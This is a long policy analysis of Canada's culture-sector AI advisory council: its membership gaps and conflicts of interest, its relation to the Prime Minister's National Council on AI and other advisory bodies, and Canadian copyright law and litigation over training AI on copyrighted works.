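Bischoff, Hénault, Jacquier, Landry, McGuffin and Power all spoke at the Banff summit. Landry gave one of the opening talks and the other five sat on panels. Jacquier and McGuffin spoke in the Build part of the programme, Hénault and Power in Protect, and Bischoff and Landry in Empower. The even split may be deliberate, but the government has not said so.

Six of the council's 12 members were among the 18 people who gave talks or sat on panels at the summit in Banff, not counting the keynote, the video address and the moderators. Two more members come from Amii and Toronto Metropolitan University, which were each represented in Banff by someone else. Eight of the 12 therefore come from organisations that the summit's organisers had already featured.

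Reappointing people from the summit makes sense because they heard the complaints about consent and disclosure in person, and some have already debated these subjects with one another. They can also add context missing from the summit's anonymised report. A council that meets only occasionally would waste much of its first year if everyone had to start from the beginning.

The council may have the same gaps as the summit. IMAA's director wrote that few invited participants were from equity-seeking communities, a Canadian term for groups that face barriers to equal treatment, and that several of those who attended had to push for an invitation. Only one organisation, the Disability Screen Office, represented disabled people, although many of them have used AI tools for years. The director also found almost no serious discussion of AI's effect on the climate. This is one participant's account,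 but organisers who choose both the guests and the speakers can easily overlook people they do not already know.

The other six appointments partly address this criticism. Kaine's association works with producers who face discrimination, Dewar has experience with First Nations data, and Soudi's research interests include climate change. No member comes from an organisation devoted mainly to disability. The ministers looked beyond the summit's speakers, but mostly to established institutions and associations.

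### Who does not have a seat

The gaps in the membership matter because a member from a neighbouring field may have different interests from the people who are missing.

| Group | Does it have a seat? | Closest members |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television directors | Yes | Bischoff |
| Actors and other performers | No | Bischoff and Kaine |
| Book authors | No | Hénault |
| Songwriters and composers | No | McGuffin |
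| Visual artists | No | None |
| Collecting societies, which license works and distribute payments | No | McGuffin and Hénault |
| Video game companies | Yes | Jacquier |
| Community news media | Yes | O'Farrell |
| Museums, libraries and archives | No | Dewar, on the control of data |
| AI startups | Yes | Power and Provins |
| Developers of large general-purpose models | No | Jacquier, Power and Provins |

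Performers have a strong claim to a seat, given the worries in Banff about cloned voices and likenesses. The Directors Guild has a seat, but ACTRA, the union for performers in English-language film, television and radio, does not. An older directory by the Ontario Bar Association lists 18,000 members for ACTRA and more than 3,800 for the guild. Directors and actors often work together, but a director might welcome a digital crowd that shortens filming by a day even though it costs the actors who would have played the crowd that day's pay.

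Writers and publishers have a similar relationship. Both want AI companies to pay for books, so Hénault can argue for that well. But the payment then has to be divided between publisher and author. If the council discussed model contract terms for that division, it would have a member from the publishers' side and nobody from a writers' organisation. McGuffin speaks about paying songwriters, but her association represents their publishers, who also take a share of the income.

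The Canadian League of Composers worked in Banff with the Screen Composers Guild of Canada, the Songwriters Association of Canada, their Quebec counterpart and the collecting society SOCAN. None of these organisations has a seat on the council. It is surprising that no collecting society does, because they already license large numbers of works and would probably run any collective licence for AI training. They would also earn fees from running it, so they have their own interest. The council could ask them to give evidence without making them members.

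The council has no visual artist or anyone who could closely represent them, although image generators compete directly with illustrators. Some of illustrators' colleagues are also keen users of AI, and BetaKit reported that graphic design and marketing have adopted it at higher rates than non-creative industries. A working illustrator or designer could tell the council how people in the same trade both use AI and lose work to it.

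It is harder to say whether the developers of the largest AI models should have a seat. These companies would have to carry out many of the measures that artists want, such as disclosing training data. Without them, the council may underestimate the practical difficulties. For example, a developer that collected text from billions of web pages may know the pages' addresses but not who owns the writing on them. Jacquier, Power and Provins know a good deal about AI, but none of them works for a company whose main business is training models for general use.

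Many people in the arts believe AI developers took their work without permission, so the council could lose the trust it is supposed to build if it gave one of these companies a permanent seat. Large companies can also afford to make their case to ministers directly, which most illustrators cannot. The council could instead invite developers to answer questions on particular subjects, which would give it the technical information without letting them help write the advice.

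The government did not publish where members live, so their geographical spread is difficult to judge. The organisations' names suggest links to Ontario, Quebec and Alberta, but not to British Columbia, Atlantic Canada or the northern territories, although national associations may have members there. Participants in Banff had asked for Francophone and Indigenous members, and the council includes people from two French-language organisations and one First Nations organisation. No member comes from an organisation specifically for Inuit or Métis people. O'Farrell's consortium covers French speakers outside Quebec, though she also comes from an association of English-language newspapers in Quebec.

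There was little public reaction to the choice of members in the first two weeks. The University of Ottawa congratulated de Beer, who said he was "delighted" to contribute, but both could be expected to be pleased. Earlier comments were about the plan for a council, not its members. CDCE welcomed the plan in March and said its own members were already coming forward to take part. IMAA's director called the announcement "a somewhat anti-climactic ending" to the summit, but said many participants wanted to keep meeting. It is too early to know whether the groups without a seat accept the ministers' choices.

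### Members with something to gain

Several members' organisations could make or lose money because of the council's advice. Musical AI is the clearest example. If the government required AI music companies to pay according to which songs influenced each track, those companies would need technology like Power's. Even without such a rule, he might learn what officials were considering before his competitors did.

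The publishers represented by Hénault and McGuffin would gain from a rule that makes developers buy licences. Ubisoft owns the copyright in its games and might want payment if another company trained on them, but it also develops AI tools and could benefit from easy access to other people's work. Jacquier and the publishers may therefore disagree about which arguments have merit.

Other interests involve public money. The Alberta government is giving Amii $50 million over five years, partly to increase the use of AI in healthcare, public services and industry, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Alberta pumps $50 million into Amii, its AI centre* (2026). This gives Amii a reason to count wider use of AI as success. Flybits, an AI company, is the Creative AI Hub's co-founding partner and supports some of the hub's activities. Toronto Metropolitan University lists winning research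 grants among the hub's aims. Compétence Culture could benefit from more federal spending on training.

People tend to believe in policies that help their own organisations, and they may do so sincerely. None of this means that a member has done anything improper, but an artist reading the council's advice could reasonably wonder whether it recommended licensing software because the software works or because a member sells it. Smaller competitors without a seat on the council might wonder the same thing.

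Even so, excluding these members would deprive the council of practical knowledge. Someone who has negotiated a music licence knows which terms AI companies refuse, and someone who runs an AI startup knows how long it takes to clear the rights to a catalogue and what happens when two people claim the same song.

Members with opposing interests can also check each other's claims. If Hénault said that disclosing training data would be easy, Jacquier could describe the records a developer would have to keep. This works less well when one side is missing. The council has no large model developer to dispute the price of a licence and no author to dispute a publisher's share of the payment.

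The council's mix of interests is least useful on spending, because most of the organisations on it could benefit from more federal money for AI in the arts and no member has an obvious reason to argue for less. Ministers should therefore expect broad support for new programs and give it limited weight. An agreement between Ubisoft and the book publishers on disclosure would be better evidence that a proposal is workable, because each side would have reason to object.

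The government could also treat narrow recommendations differently from general ones. A proposal that developers disclose their training data would help many rights holders, including some who disagree on other issues, while one that they use a particular type of tracing software would mainly help the few companies that sell it. Power could explain how such software works and leave the decision on that proposal to the other members.

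### What rotation could change

Canadian Heritage says the membership will rotate "over time" but has not published a schedule. In March, IMAA reported that members would rotate every year, and the Canadian League of Composers reported that the council would meet every six months. If both plans still hold, a member serving one year would attend about two meetings, and the current members have already had their first.

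Two meetings would give members little time to study a subject and draft advice. Annual rotation could instead replace only four of the twelve members each year. Once this system was established, members would serve three years and attend about six meetings each, and eight experienced members would remain after each rotation.

Those seats could go to some of the groups now missing. An author could replace a publisher, or an actor could replace a director, so that both sides of a working relationship eventually had a seat. Rotation would also limit the advantage any one company gets from access to officials. But new members would have no say in advice the council had already delivered. If the council dealt with licensing in its first year and appointed its first author in the second, the author would arrive after publishers had helped settle the terms.

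The ministers could avoid this by choosing the council's subjects before they choose its next members. The council would need an actor for a year spent on digital copies of performers, or an archivist for a year spent on public archives. If a subject could not wait for the next rotation, the council could invite the people most affected to its meetings, as long as it let them comment on the advice before it went to the ministers.

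## How it relates to the Prime Minister's National Council on AI

Carney launched the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence (the National Council) seven weeks before Miller and Solomon named the culture council's members. The National Council has a much wider task than the culture council. It advises on the whole AI for All strategy, from data centres to the protection of democracy. Both councils advise on that strategy, but the government has not announced any formal link between them.

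### Who sits on the National Council

The National Council has 13 members, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of them, Patrick Pichette, sits ex officio, presumably because of his new job as head of the government's Digital Transformation Agency. The table groups the members by main field, using the backgrounds given in BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026).

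| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| AI research and governance | Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher and founder of Mila; Sanja Fidler, University of Toronto computer scientist and former head of an Nvidia lab; Gillian Hadfield, professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University; Valérie Pisano, CEO of Mila |
| Investment and banking | Ajay Agrawal, co-founder of the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners; John Graham, CEO of the pension investor CPP Investments; Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures; Louis Vachon, former head of National Bank of Canada |
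| Technology and consulting | Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare; Eric Lamarre, special adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey |
| Government | Thomas Pitfield, senator and Carney's former principal secretary; Jody Thomas, former national security adviser; Patrick Pichette |

These members have closer ties to the largest AI companies than the culture council's members do. Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now does part-time research at Google (Dino, 2026, *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*). She would know how such companies react to a new rule, and the culture council will have to look outside its membership for that knowledge.

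No member of the National Council comes from an organisation of artists, publishers or performers. Pisano comes closest, having been chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil earlier in her career, according to ISED's *Member biographies*. She also runs Mila, the institute guiding the work on a cultural data strategy. She could tell the investors on the council about a circus company's concerns when hiring performers, but Carney did not appoint her to represent the arts.

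### What Carney wants advice on

Carney asked the National Council to advise on how AI for All should develop. The goals he named include faster adoption, Canadian companies large enough to compete internationally ("national champions"), and computing power and data storage under Canadian control (sovereign AI infrastructure). The members will also advise on making AI safer, protecting democracy and sharing the economic benefits. Carney expects them to suggest partnerships and new "missions" to follow the one planned for health.

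Several of the goals on this list could involve culture, although it is not listed itself. Suppose the National Council recommended public support for a Canadian company training a French-language model on copyrighted novels and songs. Advisers who wanted the company to catch up with American competitors might treat licence fees as a cost to keep down, while a Quebec publisher would see them as income that authors and publishers had earned.

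A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet, will support the National Council. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for making and carrying out policy decisions, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. For instance, if the National Council recommended a text and data mining exception, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, would have to defend the bill in Parliament, not the council members who proposed it.

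Carney's office told The Canadian Press that he would "play an active role" in setting the National Council's agenda, especially on subjects where departments' mandates overlap, BNN Bloomberg reported. Joly, Miller and Solomon each have a part in AI and copyright, so Carney has a reason to put AI training on the agenda.

His involvement also complicates the government's description of the advice as independent. The members can say what they think, but the Prime Minister helps choose the questions, one member used to direct his political staff as principal secretary, and another heads a government agency. Still, a prime minister is more likely to use advice he asked for. The National Council could protect its independence by raising some subjects itself and publishing its conclusions on them.

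### The two councils compared

The table compares the two councils on the points that affect their influence.

| | Culture council | National Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced the members | Miller and Solomon, 19 November 2026 | Carney, 2 October 2026 |
| Whom it advises | The two ministers and the cultural sector | The government, with Carney helping to set the agenda |
| Scope | AI's effects on culture, and the implementation of AI for All | The implementation and evolution of AI for All, including the economy, safety and democracy |
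| Size | 12 | 13, one of them ex officio |
| Where members come from | Cultural industry groups, AI companies and institutes, universities, a First Nations data organisation | AI research, investment, technology, consulting, government |
| Staff support | None announced | A small team in the Privy Council Office |
| Changes of membership | Rotation planned | None announced |
| Published rules | Terms of reference not readily available | Terms of reference not readily available |

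The difference between the two councils' mandates could matter a good deal. Canadian Heritage asked the culture council to guide the strategy's "implementation", while Carney asked the National Council to advise on its "evolution" as well. Deciding which artists can apply to the Creative Technology Program is implementation, but adding a promise about paying creators whose work is used to train AI, which the strategy now lacks, would be evolution. On paper, then, the change that creators' groups want most falls to the National Council, where they have no seat. Miller and Solomon can still ask the culture council for advice on it, and it would be wise to do so.

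Part-time advisers also depend on staff to write briefing papers, ask departments for figures and follow up after meetings. Officials in the Privy Council Office deal with every department, so they can find out fairly easily what Joly's and Miller's officials each think about a proposal. Canadian Heritage probably provides staff for the culture council, but has not announced any arrangement.

### Other federal groups that advise on AI

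BNN Bloomberg called the National Council at least the fourth AI advisory council that the Liberal government has appointed. There have been six since 2019 if the count includes a safety group and the now-finished AI Strategy Task Force.

The oldest is the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 council), which advises the industry minister and the government on Canada's strengths in AI and on economic growth. Its 11 listed members include the heads of Canada's three national AI institutes, a Canadian Tire executive and the CEO of the First Nations Technology Council. Another member, Mèlika Carroll, is head of public policy at Cohere, which develops AI for businesses. If the council discusses disclosure rules, creators' groups could learn something about how a Canadian AI developer would respond to one.

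The 2019 council is also the most open of these bodies. It has public terms of reference, and ISED's *Meeting summaries* record what members discussed without naming who said what. In September 2023, for example, officials asked members how well a draft voluntary code for generative AI reflected their earlier comments. Members questioned whether watermarking was feasible and suggested changes to the wording. Readers can therefore see which arguments ministers' officials had heard, which is not yet possible for the culture council.

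But as of April 2026, ISED had published no summary of any meeting between November 2023 and June 2025, a period in which generative AI spread quickly and the government consulted on copyright. Either the council did not meet for 19 months or ISED did not publish what happened. The members met by video in June 2025 and discussed two subjects, the use of AI in the public service and Canada's plans for the G7. A standing council can exist for years without meeting often enough to influence a particular decision, and the culture council faces the same risk.

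The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group has a narrower task, which is to advise on risks from developing and using AI across the economy. The government launched it after opening the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024. ISED describes the group as "associated with" the 2019 council.

The AI and Labour Advisory Council (the labour council) is the body most similar to the culture council. Solomon said on 7 May 2026 that the government was about to set it up (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI's impact on workers*). His office described it as a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry" (BetaKit, *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*). The labour council would advise on AI's effects on jobs and give workers a direct voice in how the government governs AI.

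The labour council held its first meeting by early October, according to the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026). The government promised to create it seven weeks after promising the culture council, but the labour council met first, by at least six weeks. One possible reason is that unions already have leaders who can speak for their members, whereas ministers had to choose individuals from a cultural sector that ranges from dance to video games.

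Its membership also works differently, with representatives of 12 unions sitting alongside Solomon, Senator Hassan Yussuff and John Zerucelli, the Secretary of State for Labour. The unions can question Solomon directly, but they may find it harder to agree on a criticism of his policy in his presence. At the first meeting, CUPE asked for legal changes, including a ban on emotion recognition at work and on automated decisions to discipline or dismiss people. It wanted the government to add such protections to Bill C-36, a privacy bill, and to require employers to consult unions before introducing AI.

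Some of this would help people in the arts. A broadcaster's employees could benefit from a rule requiring their employer to consult them before replacing their voices with synthetic ones. A freelance illustrator without a union would gain little, and might not be represented by either the labour council, which hears from unions, or the culture council, which has no visual artist.

### How the councils could be connected

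The culture council reports to Miller and Solomon. The National Council has better access to Carney but no announced authority over the culture council's work. By contrast, the 2019 council's working groups have needed its approval. In November 2023, the full council approved a report on AI and Indigenous communities after one of these groups had endorsed it, according to ISED.

The councils could instead be complementary, each supplying what the other lacks. ISED writes that the National Council "complements the work of existing advisory bodies" and will build on the work of the 2019 council and the safety group. In early November, ISED's page did not list the culture council. That is weak evidence of neglect, because the culture council had no members yet and the page also left out the labour council, which had already met. ISED may have updated the list since then.

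The two councils have different expertise: McGuffin understands how songwriters earn a living, and Jacobs understands how AI startups raise money. This can improve policy only if someone combines what they know, for example by sending one council's draft to the other for comment. The government has not announced a way to do this.

The culture council has no members in common with the National Council or the 2019 council. Its nearest tie to the 2019 council is through Amii, which employs Provins and whose CEO, Cam Linke, is a member of the 2019 council. Shared members are common among the other bodies. Bengio and Pisano sit on both the National Council and the 2019 council. Agrawal and Pichette came to the National Council from the AI Strategy Task Force, as BetaKit noted. Diane Gutiw, who co-chairs the 2019 council, was also on the Task Force, according to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*.

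The councils are therefore best described as parallel. Each gives its own advice on AI for All, and ministers or officials have to notice when the advice conflicts. Solomon is the obvious person to do so, since he oversees AI policy, receives the culture council's advice and sits on the labour council. Miller has no announced role in the National Council, so he may depend on Solomon or the Privy Council Office to tell him when that council is discussing something that affects artists.

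### A test case: disclosing training data

Suppose, for example, that the government considered a law requiring every company that offers generative AI in Canada to publish a list of the works it used to train its models. Five existing bodies would have a reason to comment. Their concerns, listed below, are guesses based on their mandates and members.

| Body | Who receives its advice | A likely concern |
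|---|---|---|
| Culture council | Miller and Solomon | Whether rights holders can recognise their works and ask for payment |
| National Council | Carney and the government | Whether the rule would slow Canadian companies or make AI safer |
| 2019 council | The industry minister and the government | What records developers keep, and what compliance would cost |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | The government | Whether outside experts could check the data for dangerous material |
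| Labour council | Solomon and the other politicians on it | Whether employers supplied recordings of their workers for training |

The advice would be most likely to conflict over how much detail to require. A novelist needs to see the titles of her books. A developer that cannot match the pages it copied to their authors would rather publish a general description, such as "books, news sites and public forums". This would be easy to produce, and some of it would be useful to a safety researcher, but the novelist could not tell from it whether she had a claim.

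The two councils could also disagree about exemptions. The National Council might want to spare small Canadian companies the cost of keeping detailed records while they grow. But a company with 20 employees can train a music generator on millions of songs, so an exemption based on staff numbers could cover products that compete with songwriters. The culture council might prefer to exempt companies that train on few works, however many people they employ. Both councils could accept this if the paperwork were simple enough for a startup.

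Members of the culture council might also disagree with one another. Publishers would probably want a searchable public list of the material developers used. Dewar might object that such a list could tell strangers about recordings of a First Nation's ceremonies, including where to find them. A rule written only for novels and pop songs would overlook that risk. Instead of listing the recordings publicly, a developer could tell the community privately what it used and let the community decide what to make public.

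If Miller and Solomon accepted the culture council's advice, they would take a proposal to the cabinet, which Carney chairs. Carney might already have different advice from the National Council that Miller had never seen, and Joly might have heard from the 2019 council about the costs. Each minister would have credible expert advice, and they could spend months arguing over differences that the experts might have settled quickly.

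The Privy Council Office could prevent much of this by sending all the councils the same written question at the same time and sharing their answers. A joint meeting of a few members would help with the hardest points. For example, Hadfield and de Beer, who both have legal expertise, could work out what a disclosure rule should say. The councils need not agree, but ministers would benefit from knowing whether they disagree about facts, such as the cost of keeping records, or about whose interests should come first.

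### The campaign for civil society seats

The National Council's membership drew criticism within weeks. AI by All's open letter *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, dated October 2026, asked Carney, Solomon, Joly and the council's members to broaden the membership. The campaigners had sorted the 13 members by sector and found many from government, academia, finance, technology and consulting, but nobody clearly there to represent civil society groups such as charities, community organisations and human rights advocates.

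They asked for seats for labour, disabled people, young people, independent media and equity-seeking groups, among others. They also wanted a separate process for Indigenous peoples, which First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments would help design on a "Nation-to-Nation basis". This is a much larger demand than a seat, because it would treat Indigenous governments as governments with constitutional rights rather than as an interest group like business or labour.

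The campaigners accept that the members have valuable expertise, some of it gained in the public interest. But they object that people who build AI, invest in it or study it may know little about, for example, a disabled person who loses a benefit because of an automated decision. The criticism is reasonable, but sorting members by their main job can hide other experience. Pisano, for example, co-founded a project on bias.

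It is unclear how many people and organisations have signed. The counter on the campaign's website has shown zero, probably because of a technical fault. According to the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's statement *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI today* (2026), more than 160 civil society organisations and experts signed an earlier letter in October 2025, but that letter protested against the government's 30-day consultation on the AI strategy. Its signatures are not evidence of support for the new demands.

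### A separate council or a seat on the main one

The culture council could look like an answer to the part of this complaint about the arts, since it gives people from the cultural sector their own body. It could also be a way of keeping them off the council that advises Carney on AI.

A separate council gives culture much more time. An artist on the National Council would be one of 14 members and would have to represent dancers, novelists and game designers at meetings that also covered data centres, national security and pensions. The culture council can spend a whole meeting on how song licences work, and its advice still reaches the minister responsible for AI. The labour council similarly lets unions discuss workplace monitoring in detail.

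But a specialist council can be limited to specialist questions, while the National Council may shape decisions that determine how much choice artists have later, such as which Canadian AI companies receive support and on what terms. If the National Council backed a company whose business depended on free access to copyrighted works, the culture council could be asked to advise on the effects only after the money had been committed. Ministers could also respond to demands for arts or labour seats on the National Council by pointing out that both already have their own councils.

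Campaigners have asked for separate bodies as well as seats on government ones. In 2025, some wanted a council for civil society and communities alongside the Task Force, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. The Task Force already included CUPE and the First Nations Technology Council. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union, asks in *Artificial intelligence* for both seats on the government's AI advisory committee and a permanent joint committee on AI and labour. Unions and community groups evidently see value in having one place to work out their position and another to argue for it.

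The same approach would suit culture. The separate council is better for detailed advice, but it does not give the sector a say when Carney's advisers weigh culture against other priorities. It also does little to address the wider complaint in the open letter, because most council members come from industry groups, companies and universities, and the council deals with only one sector. The council includes one First Nations data expert, but this does not replace talks with Indigenous governments.

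Carney could give a culture council member a seat on the National Council, much as Bengio and Pisano already connect the National Council to the 2019 council. That member could warn the culture council when a decision affecting artists was coming and explain the culture council's advice to National Council members who had never negotiated a licence. If Carney did not want to enlarge the National Council, he could invite a culture council member whenever copyright, training data or French-language AI was on the agenda, which would be easier to arrange but more likely to be forgotten.

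## Copyright and payment for works used to train AI

The hardest question before the culture council is whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works without asking or paying the owners. Several members' employers would gain or lose money depending on the answer. Neither Miller nor Solomon is responsible for the Copyright Act, and judges may settle parts of the dispute before the council finishes its advice. Canadian rules may also not apply to the large developers that train their models in the United States.

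No official text puts copyright on the council's agenda. Canadian Heritage did not name it in the council's mandate, and ISED left it out of AI for All. The closest is the Government of Canada's report on the Banff summit, where participants described copyright and licensing as "foundational issues". Members may therefore have to raise the subject themselves.

### What the law leaves unsettled

The Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the sole right to reproduce a work, or any substantial part of it, in any material form. If a company builds a music generator by downloading and storing recordings, each stored file is a copy in the ordinary legal sense. During training, the company's computers also briefly load pieces of those files into memory. The Act permits some temporary copies that are essential to a technological process, but only when they serve a use that does not itself infringe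 copyright. A judge would therefore have to decide whether the training was lawful before the company could rely on this exception.

It is less clear whether the finished model contains copies of the works, and Canadian courts have not settled the question. The model consists of numbers and does not store recordings as such, but some models can reproduce passages from works that appeared often in their training data. A court might decide that a model able to reproduce a song's melody contains a copy of it.

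Copying is also lawful if it counts as fair dealing, a right to use works without permission for purposes listed in the Act. The purposes include research, private study, education, criticism and news reporting. Training is not on the list, so a developer would probably argue that it is research. The Supreme Court of Canada read that word broadly in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), when it held that lawyers working for paying clients could be doing research.

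The developer would then have to show that its copying was fair. Judges consider the purpose and character of the copying, how much was copied, what alternatives the developer had, the nature of the works and the effect on them. Copying millions of whole songs to sell a product that competes with them would count against the developer, though it might count in its favour that no listener hears the stored files. Creators' groups cannot rely much on the argument that the developer could have bought a licence, because the Supreme Court held in the same case that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness.

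American rulings give limited guidance on Canadian law. In a case against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, a US judge found that training on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". The law firm Smart & Biggar wrote that Canadian courts could not easily adopt this reasoning. A developer in Canada must first show that its copying fits a purpose on a closed list, which American fair use does not have.

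Canada also has less legal guidance than before. In 2024, in a dispute over a news subscription, the Federal Court made declarations about fair dealing and digital locks (technical barriers that restrict access to a work). The Federal Court of Appeal set those declarations aside in 2026, and Smart & Biggar expects the resulting uncertainty to matter to companies assessing the legal risks of AI training.

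### Where the lawsuits stand

Canada's best-known case began in November 2024, when a group of news publishers sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in Ontario. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. On 13 November 2026 the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected that argument, so Ontario judges may hear the case, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The news agency is itself a plaintiff, alongside Torstar, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and CBC/Radio-Canada. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

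The appeal concerned a 2025 ruling that let the case continue against six OpenAI companies and dismissed it against four others. The judge found that OpenAI did business in Ontario through online activities such as collecting data from websites and selling services to users. The lawyer Sookman (2025) wrote that the judge did not decide whether the Copyright Act covers copying in another country. That issue concerns the merits of the case, as the law firm Cassels also noted, and OpenAI can still raise it.

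On 24 November, after the Ontario ruling, the Federal Court struck four authors' class action against Meta because the copying and training for Meta's Llama models had happened in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). The two rulings are consistent because the Ontario judges decided which court could hear a dispute, while the Federal Court decided whether Canadian copyright law applied to Meta's conduct.

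The Meta decision could matter more to artists than anything in AI for All. If other judges agree with it, a developer could copy Canadian songs on a server in Virginia and owe nothing under Canadian copyright law, even if the same training in Toronto would require a licence. Sookman had argued in 2025 that earlier decisions supported this conclusion, because they treated where a copy is made as the only relevant factor for the right of reproduction.

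The news publishers also argue that OpenAI copied material from websites hosted in Canada, broke the sites' terms of use and unjustly enriched itself. Four of them sued Anthropic on 6 October, making similar claims and also alleging that the company had bypassed technical measures against copying. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when the suit became public, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026), and no court has tested the allegations.

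Mach's *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content* (2026) reported a suit by another plaintiff, VerticalScope, which runs online forums. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *WORLD Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) listed several more in February.

| Plaintiffs | Defendant | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers | OpenAI | Going ahead in Ontario after the appeal ruling of 13 November 2026 |
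| News publishers | Anthropic | Filed in Ontario on 6 October 2026 |
| VerticalScope | OpenAI | Reported in May 2026 |
| Four authors (*Clare*) | Meta | Struck by the Federal Court on 24 November 2026 |
| Authors in British Columbia and Quebec | Meta | Continuing in early December 2026 |
| MacKinnon | Anthropic, Databricks and Nvidia | Listed in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in February 2026 |
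| Robillard; Sabourin | OpenAI | Listed in the Quebec Superior Court in February 2026 |

A trial could also go badly for creators. In *The OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit*, Osman (2025) asked whether the publishers' suit might backfire on Canadian media. It could, for example, if a judge accepted that training is fair dealing, because developers that now buy licences partly to avoid lawsuits would have less reason to renew them.

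### The creators' case

CDCE wants developers to obtain permission before training, pay for the works and disclose what they used. In a statement a week after the strategy's launch, CDCE argued that the Copyright Act already requires prior authorisation, "subject to limited exceptions". It asked the government to confirm this and to rule out a broad text and data mining exception. Individual or collective licensing could then grow, and Canada's existing collecting societies could handle much of it.

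The economic part of this argument is persuasive. A developer has little reason to buy what it can legally take for free, so a copyright exception would weaken creators' bargaining position. Licensing also depends on disclosure. The Government of Canada reported that one participant in Banff said there could be no trust or market without transparency.

CDCE's legal premise is less secure. Nobody yet knows whether fair dealing, one of the exceptions it mentions in passing, covers AI training. The Meta ruling also raises a territorial problem, because a requirement to get permission does not help a Canadian novelist if the developer's copying falls outside the Copyright Act's territorial scope.

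Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised a different objection in *AI Without Canada* (2026). He argued that requiring consent could leave less Canadian content in training data, so AI systems would represent the country poorly. This risk is real for small publishers, because a developer might license one large American catalogue and decide that 50 small Canadian ones were not worth the paperwork.

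Creators can answer that they want to sell licences and that collective licensing would cut the paperwork. Hamish Mertins-Kirkwood of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives told Global News that artists were asking for consent, compensation and credit, not for developers to leave their work out. AI models may also have been trained on much Canadian work already. A music industry witness told the House of Commons heritage committee that AI companies had scraped "nearly every song ever written by a Canadian songwriter", according to University Affairs' *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act*. That claim is hard to check unless the companies disclose their training data.

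### The AI companies' case

Google told the government during its consultation that existing law already exempts AI training, but that an explicit exemption would make this clear. The Canadian company Cohere also wanted the law to state that training does not violate copyright. CFJC Today's *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026) reports both positions.

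Google has requested an exemption it believes it already has. A company can expect to win a lawsuit and still want to avoid years of legal fees, and investors may prefer a clear statute to a lawyer's prediction. A clear statute matters most to smaller companies, which cannot afford to fight several cases at once.

People who argue that training should be treated as lawful usually start from what a model learns. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but it doesn't protect ideas, musical styles or facts about language. If a model learns that a blues song often has 12 bars, it has learned something that any musician may use. Supporters of a copyright exception for training also argue that nobody could find and pay the owners of billions of web pages.

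Creators can accept the point about style and still object to the copying, because the developer reproduces whole recordings to extract those patterns. Machines also increase the scale of the competition, since a musician who studies blues records may write a few dozen songs, while a generator can produce thousands in a day. Owners are much harder to find for anonymous web pages than for songs, because music publishers and collecting societies already keep records of who owns the songs. Lawmakers would ignore this difference if they wrote a single exception for all types of work.

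The Meta ruling gives Canadian developers a better argument for changing the law. If the Act applies only to copying in Canada, strict licensing rules would raise costs for companies that train in Canada but not for competitors that train in the United States. An exception would remove that disadvantage at creators' expense. The government could instead require disclosure from every company that sells AI services in Canada, wherever it trains its models, though that would probably need legislation.

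### Five years of consultation

The federal government consulted on copyright and AI in 2021, and on generative AI in 2023. In their February 2025 report on the later consultation, officials recorded that creators wanted "consent, credit, and compensation", while technology companies wanted an exception for text and data mining. In 2023, Global News reported proposed amendments to an AI bill that would have let the government regulate the use of copyrighted content, but the bill died in Parliament.

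In June 2025, Solomon said a new regulatory framework for AI would include copyright provisions. He supported payment for creators but expected the courts to set the limits, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. That summer, his office said it planned to address copyright in the AI strategy. The 50-page strategy, published a year later, did not contain the word "copyright".

Solomon's parliamentary secretary, Taleeb Noormohamed, told Global News that the strategy was a "living document" that was never meant to cover everything about AI, and that Solomon and Miller were still discussing copyright. He thought it was better to get the answer right than to rush, because the subject involved several jurisdictions and difficult choices about payment and consent. This explains why the strategy contained no solution, but not why ISED did not even acknowledge the problem, especially after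 Solomon's office had said the strategy would address it.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told CFJC Today that Canada might be waiting to see what larger countries do, because incompatible rules could carry risks. Trade may be another reason for caution. In March, Miller did not answer when a reporter asked whether Canada would support or oppose a text and data mining exception if the United States raised it in trade talks.

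In April 2026, the parliamentary heritage committee recommended "a clear opt-in consent requirement" for using copyrighted works in training. A developer would need the owner's permission before using a song, rather than being free to use it until the owner objects, as under an opt-out system. The committee also wanted developers to disclose more about the works they use, so that owners could authorise and license them. It separately recommended that cultural funds support human creative jobs, and that Canadian Heritage conduct or pay for research on how AI affects creators, according to the House of Commons.

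The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *CHPC Committee Meeting* (2026) records that the committee formally asked the government for a comprehensive response. In June, a spokesperson for Miller said there was no news about the government's plans for copyright or about a possible statement on an exception. The 120 days that parliamentary rules allow for a response ran out in August, and no response was readily available in early December.

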